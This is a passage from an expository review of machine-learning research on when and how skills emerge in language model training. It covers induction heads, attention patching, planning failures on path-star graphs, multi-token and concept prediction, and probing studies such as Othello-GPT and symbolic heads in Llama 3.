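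Some skills vary less between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations and found close agreement in most cases. The larger differences tended to be on phenomena the models learned poorly. A comparison of three seeds can easily miss a skill that only some runs learn, though. If one run in ten fails to learn it, all three will succeed 73% of the time.

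### Attention heads and induction heads

Zhao and colleagues' results do not show what the successful networks have that the others lack. One possible difference is how they move information from one part of a text to another. In a transformer, attention heads do this. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The full set of weights for a text is the head's attention pattern.

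*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose "Dursleys", split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", has already appeared in a story, and the network now reads "Durs" again. The first head has recorded at each position which token came before it, so the position of "leys" carries a record of "Durs". The second, called an induction head, finds the position whose record matches the current token and raises the predicted probability that "leys" comes next. In symbols, the rule is $[A][B]\dots[A] \to [B]$. It works for any tokens, even random ones, so it is an abstraction, though a very simple one. The rule can also cause mistakes. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", networks that had learned it became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

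Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the networks became much better at using a long context. Before this period, their loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower. The change was visible as a bump in the average loss.

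One-layer networks never went through this change, as expected if an induction head needs information from an earlier head. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could also use the preceding token, one-layer networks improved as well. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all their in-context learning. This is good causal evidence for small networks, but the evidence for the largest ones was only a correlation, based on about 15 snapshots of training. Some other change at the same time could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

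### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the same kind of change behind other skills. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt was a string followed by a copy missing its last token, and the model had to supply that token. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

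Among models of the same size, the skill appeared at very different points in training. The probability of the right token stayed low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), usually 1,000 training steps apart. Probability is a continuous score, so pass-or-fail marking did not cause this jump. The researchers saw similar changes when models had to complete a word that appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people was receiving something.

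They then used patching to test whether attention caused the jump. They ran the first checkpoint that could do the task on a prompt and recorded the attention pattern of each head. They ran the previous checkpoint on the same prompt but forced one head to use the recorded pattern, leaving all the model's parameters unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They ranked the heads by this effect and patched up to 16 of the best together, which recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Patching any single head was not enough to do this. For the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that the model should copy.

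The rest of the earlier network could therefore already produce the answer once it received the right information. This is stronger evidence than seeing two changes happen at the same time, but copying consists mostly of finding the right information, so the result may not extend to problems that also need several steps of calculation. Each test also used a single prompt, and the skill appeared at different times for different prompts. In Pythia 410M, the sets of important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average. This is well above the 5% expected by chance, but it does not suggest that one mechanism switches on for every prompt at once.

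### Why some patterns are hard to find

In ordinary text, researchers don't know in advance which attention pattern a network should learn, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a known answer. A network reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more, each of which says whether the number of 1s in three of the original positions is odd or even. If $x$ is the original row of bits, the new row is

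$$y = Ax \bmod 2,$$

where $A$ is a table with three 1s in each row, marking the positions that matter. The task is called a sparse linear map because most of the table is zeros.

A one-layer transformer made no progress for long stretches and then suddenly learned to predict a single output bit. In the case the researchers examined, two attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly came to focus on the positions in one row of $A$. Models trained from different random seeds learned the rows at different times and in different orders. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct positions from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately, so the obstacle had been learning which positions to attend to.

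The task was hardest when each output depended on about half the inputs. This may be partly because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose three. With 32 input bits, networks failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them. Adding attention heads helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find the pattern. This could explain why larger language models acquire such skills earlier and more reliably, but size alone is not enough, since adding layers made this task harder to learn.

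Researchers can also test the importance of attention by transplanting trained attention components into an untrained network. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) studied models that had a short first round of training on natural language before their main training. After 10 million words of main training, their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain their predictions are, was 45% lower than that of models starting from random weights. A random network given only the induction heads and the parts that feed into them recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, the models starting from random weights had largely caught up, and the original advantage had shrunk to 1%.

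### The order of skills

The time at which a skill appears can be random, but the stages models go through may be more regular. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine versions of Pythia 160M with different seeds, data orders or starting weights. On a test with a repeated name, all nine did worse than chance for a period, with an average accuracy of 27.7% at the lowest point. Replacing the repetition with a different name reduced the models' preference for the wrong answer. This suggests they had learned to copy names before learning when not to.

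Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether much larger base models learn skills in a common order. They gave 91 simple tests to models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, using about 20 checkpoints from each model's training. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the model reached at least 80% accuracy. Copying came early, followed by changing letters to capitals, forming plurals and "-ing" forms, and then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came later. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the skills was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

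The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They argue that a fixed threshold is better because a weak model can quickly reach half of a very low maximum. But a fixed threshold puts all the skills a model never learned at the end of its order, so models that fail the same hard tests will agree more closely.

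Thirty-eight of the tests chained simpler ones together. For example, a model might have to change "run" to "running" and then put it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three before both. A chain is usually harder than its steps, which weakens this as evidence that models build skills from parts. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get the chain right only 64% of the time. The combined skill would then reach the 80% standard later even if the model had learned it separately.

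Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change over training without using the model's scores on that task. They first recorded the network's average internal activity while it did each task correctly. They then estimated the combined task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. They were much less accurate when based only on simple tasks, so the combined tasks had something in common that their parts did not capture. The method needs a model that can already do some examples of the combined task, so it can reconstruct how a skill developed but can't forecast one that no model has yet learned.

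### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

These studies chose their skills in advance, and so could miss sudden learning elsewhere. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for it without a list of skills. Their method splits the loss in two ways. It follows each predicted token $x$ separately, and it divides the change in that token's loss according to the directions in which the network's parameters moved. To a first approximation,

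$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the full set of parameters at checkpoint $t$ and each $b$ is one direction. The first factor is how steeply the loss changes along that direction, and the second is how far training moved the parameters along it. The full method adds a correction for curvature, then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

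The researchers tried this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying. Those cases made up at most 51% of the tokens in any group, compared with 97% in one of the groups produced by the researchers' method. About a third of the groups from their method improved suddenly after the ordinary loss had levelled off. So the average loss did not show a sudden improvement in carrying, the abstract part of addition.

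In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups included the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause, and phrases that rename the noun they follow. These are grammatical patterns rather than steps of reasoning, and Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the final labels after looking at examples. The method also discards tokens whose loss rises along a direction, which removed about half of the tokens in a typical direction. It shows that sudden changes can occur even when the loss curve is smooth, but not that all learning is sudden. Because the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, they have applied it only to small models.

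### Learning a skill from the rest of the data

A skill can also appear quickly because a network has learned much of what it needs from other parts of its training. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of chess games but left out the penalty for wrong predictions whenever a player was in check. The replies to check stayed in the input, but training did not directly teach the models to predict them.

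A model with 64 million parameters gave 48% of its probability to moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Among legal replies alone, however, its top choice matched the move actually played 64% of the time, against 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. It had learned a good deal about which moves suit a position, but not that check makes most moves illegal. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing penalties, chess models learned to escape check with less than 1% of the data a new network would need, or up to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. As a control, they taught the models an arbitrary rule that was just as hard for a new network to learn. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for this rule as for the real one, so they had already learned something specific to chess that made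 the real rule easier.

The timing of these skills was fairly predictable. Marosi and Antal removed part of the training signal for six skills in language models with up to 1 billion parameters, and measured how much further the loss on other text had to fall before each skill appeared. They used these measurements to predict the delay in 7-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 0.058 nats. Such forecasts start from the larger model's normal learning curve, so they can predict the effect of removing data but not when a completely new ability will appear.

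### Skills that come and go

Baherwani and colleagues assumed that a model keeps a skill once it has learned it, and this held for the simple tasks they checked. Wen, Wu and colleagues (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026) found that the assumption can fail in much larger models. They gave base models prompts in which a simple pattern conflicts with the task. For instance, three arithmetic problems have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

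On tests like this, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The swings remained when the researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of accuracy. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Scores on ordinary tests, including mathematics problems, stayed steady throughout, so the model had probably not forgotten how to subtract. More likely, it could both copy a pattern and work out the answer, and small changes in training affected which of the two controlled its output. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two compete for the network's limited capacity and that recent training data determine which one prevails. Larger models followed the task more often, but they showed the same swings on harder tests. A test of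 a single checkpoint can therefore miss an ability that the same model showed 20 billion tokens earlier.

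## Training experiments on planning ahead, and on changing what is predicted

The chain rule of probability implies that a perfect next-token predictor exists for any text, but training may not find it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a very simple planning task on which training fails. Later experiments identified some of the reasons and tested whether models plan better when trained to predict something other than the next token.

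### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node from which several paths of equal length lead outwards. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one path. It has to write out the path from start to goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

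```
        ┌──→ 8 ──→ 2  ──→ 7   goal
start 4 ┼──→ 9 ──→ 1  ──→ 3
        └──→ 5 ──→ 10 ──→ 6
```

The model sees the nine connections as pairs in a random order, such as 2–7, 4–5, 9–1, 4–8, 10–6, 1–3, 8–2, 4–9 and 5–10, and then the question "4 to 7". The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The only choice comes right after 4, and it is easy to make by working backwards, because the only connection into 7 comes from 2 and the only connection into 2 comes from 8.

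### The Clever Hans cheat

Teacher forcing reveals the true earlier nodes, which makes most of the answer trivial:

| Answer revealed so far | Node to predict | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 to 2 to 8 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the pair that starts with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the pair that starts with 2 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that has learned this lookup predicts every node after the first choice perfectly, so those nodes stop contributing to the loss. In this example, the only remaining loss is about 1.58 bits on the first choice, the same as from guessing among three equally likely paths.

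That single token provides little training signal. To predict 8, the network has to trace back two steps, and a network that gets only one of them right does no better than one that gets neither. Sparse parity is all-or-nothing in the same way. If a path needed four steps and the network had ten possible operations for each, only one of 10,000 combinations would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer this as an intuition about why training fails, and they note exceptions, such as a much shorter search when the network already tends to repeat the same operation.

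They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs with random labels: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The table gives the percentage of new graphs for which the networks wrote the whole path correctly. Each path in these graphs had five nodes.

| Network | Training | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
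|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | ordinary | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| | answer hidden | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| | answer reversed | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | ordinary | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| | answer hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| | answer reversed | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Mamba | ordinary | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| | answer hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | answer reversed | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

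After ordinary training, all three networks got every training graph right, but they had memorised the first steps of those graphs and could only guess the first step on new ones. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the networks followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This failure is separate from errors that compound during generation, because the model goes wrong at its first choice and makes almost no mistakes afterwards.

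In the "answer hidden" runs, the researchers replaced the revealed nodes with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large usually managed this, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. But hiding the answer made training much harder. The small transformer succeeded only with two short paths, Mamba never succeeded, and GPT-2 Large failed when a path had 20 nodes or the graph had 20 paths. Writing the answer from goal to start removed the difficulty almost entirely, because each node then follows from the previous one by a single lookup.

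### Changing the data instead of the objective

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that GPT-2 Large scored 50.2% on two paths, about the same as guessing, even when it had to predict only the first step. Frydenlund got the same negative result with small transformers. The cheat therefore hurts learning by removing the help that the rest of the answer could have given in learning the path, rather than by interfering with the first step directly. Neither result explains why the first step is so hard to learn from the goal alone.

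Whether a model learns the task depends partly on how the graph is written down. Frydenlund trained a model 11 times on each version of the task, using two million graphs. When the connections were shuffled, no run succeeded. When the connections of each path stayed together in order, every run solved graphs with two paths, but only one of the 11 solved graphs with five. When the question also came before the graph, every run succeeded with up to five paths. All of these runs used teacher forcing, so it doesn't make the task unlearnable. However, the ordered version may not need planning. Since the paths have a fixed length, the right first step is always the same number of tokens before the goal in the list.

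Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept the shuffled graphs and ordinary next-token training, but changed the answers. In some training examples, they copied later nodes of the path before the first step, between special markers. In the example above, the answer would become 4, then 2 between markers, then 8, 2, 7. On graphs with 5, 10 or more short paths, this raised accuracy from guessing to 100%, even when the trained model wrote the path without first stating a later node. With two paths of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% when the model wrote the path this way, but rose to 91% when it first generated a later node as a goal. The method also helped on a more realistic task, in which models execute an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes. Accuracy on the largest graphs rose from 27% to 48%.

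These results weaken the claim that next-token prediction cannot teach planning. What a model learns depends on the order of information in its training text, and text that states its goal early is much easier to predict than text that leaves the goal implicit.

### Discovering a plan and carrying it out

Mixing easy problems with hard ones also helps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes an experiment by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly, without writing out intermediate steps. The training data included shallow searches as well as deep ones, so a network could learn to trace back a step or two on the easy problems and then repeat the operation on harder ones.

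Xu and colleagues tested how far models get without such help. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, with only the first step as the target, and increased the depth until the model failed. Depth is the number of nodes after the start, so the example above has a depth of three. A model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths.

| Model | Deepest graphs it could handle |
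|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

This is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results. Their five-node paths have a depth of four, just beyond what the tiny transformer could learn, and they did not try shallower ones. Model size helped much more with the number of paths than with their depth. The tiny transformer failed with ten paths at depth three, while Qwen2.5-7B solved that case perfectly. Adding layers or attention heads to the tiny transformer did not get it past depth three.

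Depth limits a model's ability to discover a planning strategy more than its ability to carry one out. Models fine-tuned on graphs with depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but some models fine-tuned on graphs with a depth of at most five stayed above chance up to a depth of eight. Their mistakes on deeper graphs suggest that they were tracing back from the goal. In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B named a node on the correct path but not the first one, as if it had started at the goal and stopped too early.

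When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward path before answering, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after 20 training updates. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of writing, because the training examples also showed the models which steps to take. In another experiment, they gradually removed the written steps from the tiny transformer's training. It ended up solving two-path graphs of depth six without writing anything, twice the depth it had learned to solve unaided, so its earlier limit of three came from how it learned rather than from its architecture.

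The GPT-5.4 result is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune the model, so they tested its existing ability with written reasoning turned off. Without solved examples, it reached a depth of five. Its training data might have included similar puzzles, and it had gone through post-training, so its score doesn't measure what a model can learn from next-token prediction alone. The result also doesn't show that newer models are limited to a depth of seven, since the version tested dates from March 2026.

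### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction makes a model look further ahead during training without hiding the earlier text. At every position, the model predicts the next $k$ tokens from the same context, and the loss averages over them:

$$L_k = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability from the $m$-th output head, a small component that predicts the token $m$ places ahead. With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. In the earlier example with $k=2$, a model that has seen only 4 must predict both 8 and 2. It can't find 2 by looking up 8, because it hasn't seen 8 yet. It can find 2 by tracing back one step from the goal, which is an easier version of the problem of finding 8. Each training example therefore includes both easier and harder versions of the same problem, which may be why the method works on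 graphs of a single depth.

In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues introduced this version, which uses parallel heads on a shared network. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it substantially improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks, and that DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models have adopted multi-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3 predicts its additional tokens in sequence instead of in parallel. Multi-token prediction can also make text generation faster, as *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) explains, so its popularity is weak evidence that it improves reasoning.

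Huang and colleagues tested planning directly by training small transformers with different values of $k$. They generated every answer one token at a time, using only the first head. On star graphs with two five-node paths, accuracy under ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million training graphs.

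The next experiment used binary trees, in which the path branches at every node, so a network cannot cheat by working out the next node from the earlier ones. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger networks, as expected if the cheat had been holding it back. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so avoiding the cheat is not its only advantage.

The gains on other puzzles varied widely. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it must assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves three variables.

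| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The change on 3-SAT is large enough to matter, but on Countdown even predicting seven tokens added less than five points. How much the method helps depends on what information the next few tokens contain about the solution, and predicting more tokens is not always better.

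### How the extra prediction teaches backward reasoning

To explain the star-graph result, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with two layers on the smallest possible version, two paths of three nodes. Suppose the paths are 4–8–2 and 4–9–1 and the goal is 2. The input lists the pairs 9–1, 8–2, 4–9 and 4–8, followed by the goal, 2, and the start, 4. The network can find the middle node as follows:

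1. In the first layer, each position copies information from the token just before it. The final 4 picks up the goal, 2. In the list, the 2 in the pair 8–2 picks up 8.
2. In the second layer, the final position looks for its copied token, 2, in the list, and reads what that position has stored, which is 8.

This is close to an induction head in reverse, because it finds the goal in the list and predicts the token before the goal instead of the one after.

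Multi-token prediction makes the first layer easy to train. In the simplified network, the head that predicts two tokens ahead reads the first layer directly. Its target is the goal, which is always one token back, so this head trains the first layer to copy the previous token. The second layer then only has to learn to match tokens. Under ordinary training, the first layer receives its training signal through an untrained second layer that averages over every position. The right answer, 8, is somewhere in the list but never immediately before the final token, so training pushes the first layer away from copying the previous token.

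Huang and colleagues proved this for the simplified network, assuming that its layers learn one after the other. They also found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs. But ordinary training probably does better than the proof suggests. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that a model can easily learn graphs with only one node between start and goal, and Xu and colleagues excluded such graphs from their tests because solving them takes only a simple lookup. The proof is better evidence about how multi-token prediction helps than about where next-token prediction must fail.

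Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it things that are false. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a minimal model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the step from A to D, which did not exist. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to reach E strengthened the links from A to both. The same tendency can be useful. In transformers trained on random graphs, predicting two steps ahead made the internal states of routes that lead to the same place more alike, which is part of what abstraction requires. Zhong and colleagues reduced the false steps by adding a penalty that keeps each predicted state close to the state the network actually reaches.

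### Next-concept prediction

Predicting more tokens still rewards a model for exact wording. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) added a more abstract target in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. Their model, ConceptLM, averages the network's internal states over each block of four tokens to produce one vector, which they call a concept. It learns a vocabulary of typical vector segments, predicts the next block's vector as a weighted mix of them, and uses the prediction to help choose the tokens. To the usual token loss, training adds the squared distance between predicted and actual vectors,

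$$L_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m}\lVert \hat{c}_m - c_m\rVert^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of blocks, $c_m$ is the actual vector for a block and $\hat{c}_m$ is the prediction. A third term trains the vocabulary. Since a block can begin or end in the middle of a phrase, these "concepts" need not correspond to ideas that a person would recognise.

ConceptLM did better than ordinary models, but much of the gain seems to come from its structure. With a GPT-2 network of 774 million parameters, ConceptLM averaged 44.0% accuracy on nine tests, compared with 42.8% for both the ordinary model and a version with extra layers to match ConceptLM's size. ContextLM, an earlier design that also processes blocks of tokens but has no explicit concept target, scored 43.9%. When Liu and colleagues converted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ConceptLM by training it further, the average gain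 was 0.4 points.

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), by a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes the largest test so far. The team trained an 8.9-billion-parameter model of this kind on 5.73 trillion tokens, the same data used for the open model OLMo-3-7B. It reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens, and finished 2.45 points ahead on average across benchmarks and 5.99 points ahead on the GSM8K mathematics problems. These comparisons favour the new model because it is larger. Compared with an ordinary model of equal size, it used 85% of the computation and reached a slightly higher training loss. This saving is useful and shows that the method can work at scale, but it isn't evidence that predicting concepts produces a kind of reasoning that predicting tokens cannot.

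In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) use "concept" in a more familiar sense, to mean a group of interchangeable words such as "mom" and "mother". They trained Llama-3-8B to accept synonyms or broader terms as correct, using about 8,000 sentences at a time. They report better results than ordinary training on seven language tests, but the scores are erratic, with concept-trained models ranging from 33% to 86% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. There were also four times as many concept-trained models as ordinary ones, so the best of them was more likely to score highest by luck.

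### From small graphs to natural text

The path-star results show a gap in the compression argument. Tracing back from the goal describes the answers far more briefly than a list of 200,000 first steps, and the networks had the capacity to do it, but ordinary training taught them the list instead. Training can therefore fail to find a short rule that would lower the loss, even when the task consists only of applying that rule.

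Natural text gives a model more help than these graphs do. It contains easy and hard versions of the same problem, as Saparov and colleagues' training data does. Writers often state a conclusion before arguing for it, or explain a plan before carrying it out, which has a similar effect to the goals Thankaraj and colleagues inserted. Xu and colleagues point out that real proofs and programs also contain local clues that star graphs are designed to exclude. A five-step limit on star graphs therefore does not imply the same limit on everything a model does without writing out intermediate steps.

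But this help is limited. GPT-2 Large still failed on five-node paths despite having learned from a great deal of text, and much larger pretrained models managed only two more steps than a tiny transformer that had seen no text. The same problem could arise when a text gives no hint of its plan until the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which a friend's betrayal turns out to have been a double agent's trick. The author had to invent the trick first, but a model that sees the betrayal and the confession can predict the resolution without learning to plan it. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them.

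They have not tested this on stories and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training does produce a little foresight. Wyatt and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in which researchers could predict two or three tokens ahead from a single internal state. But this doesn't show that the model chose those tokens to reach a goal, and the double-agent story would require planning across several scenes.

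## What inspection of the networks' insides shows

Reading upcoming tokens from GPT-J's internal state showed that the state contained information about them, but not that the model used it. To test whether a network uses such information, researchers have to change its internal state as well as read it.

### Probes and interventions

At every layer, a transformer holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token it has read. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun, while the network itself stays fixed. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies the list $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and converts the result into probabilities:

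$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe 2016 to 2019 as the most productive years for probing. They also caution researchers about what they conclude from the presence of information alone.

A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, so a probe's score means little without a baseline. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia text, then trained a simple output layer as a probe to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. The largest model scored 44.7 out of 100 with its pretrained layers frozen, 26.1 with random layers instead, and 65.8 when they trained the whole network on the task. Learning to predict the next token therefore accounted for a little under half of the improvement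 from random layers to full training. The comparison is imperfect because the numbers that represent each token at the input stayed trainable in all three cases.

The researchers also switched off neurons that responded mainly to the doer of an action. This made small models perform worse, but in large models these neurons interfered with the task. A neuron can evidently respond to a concept without helping the network use it.

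In an intervention, researchers keep the input the same, alter the network's internal numbers to represent a different fact, and check whether the output changes to match. Patching is one way to do this.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip discs from much earlier in the game, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of the squares played, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

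To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that start on square C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. This copy still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than a probe of an untrained network. A probe with one more layer got 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues then changed the network's activations until this second probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the network's favoured moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. Because no training game could have contained those boards, this is strong evidence that the network computes moves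 from an internal representation of the board.

The linear probe had failed because it used the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black and white swap these roles after every move, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading each time. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the categories, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Changing a disc then took only one addition at each layer,

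$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the probe's direction for the new category and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This left an average of 0.10 mistakes.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. If the network always computed the board before the moves, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable first, and this became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal anyway. Editing the network's internal board still changed late-game moves as expected, with 0.11 mistakes on average. Othello-GPT therefore seems to use both a board and simpler rules.

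### Variables and rules in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for abstraction in Llama 3 70B, a large open model. Each prompt contained two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. After "lamp, river, lamp" and "coin, grass, coin", for instance, "shoe, piano" should continue with "shoe". This pattern is called ABA. Under the other pattern, ABB, the answer would be "piano". The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between words were no help, and the model was right 95% of the time. They identified three groups of attention heads:

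1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each example with the earlier ones and record the position of the match. This marks the word as A or B, largely independently of which word it is.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks from the finished examples to predict that the next item is an A.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word in the A position of the unfinished example, which is "shoe".

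The researchers compared prompts built from examples such as "lamp, river, lamp" and "river, lamp, lamp" to separate a word's role from its identity. The final "lamp" is an A in the first example and a B in the second. Patching the abstraction heads' output from one prompt into another pushed the model towards the answer required by the first prompt's rule. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost no heads were left.

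This is good evidence that a language model can use variables, but only on a very simple task with two possible rules. Each patching test used just 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The marks also retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated what causes such heads to form. They trained networks with GPT-2's design from scratch on similar patterns, then replaced the internal mark for A with the mark for B, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this switched the answer to the one required by the other rule. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

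| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000) |
| Number of different tokens | 5% (100) | close to 100% (500) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2) | 95% (10) |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | near 0% (all) | 98% (none) |

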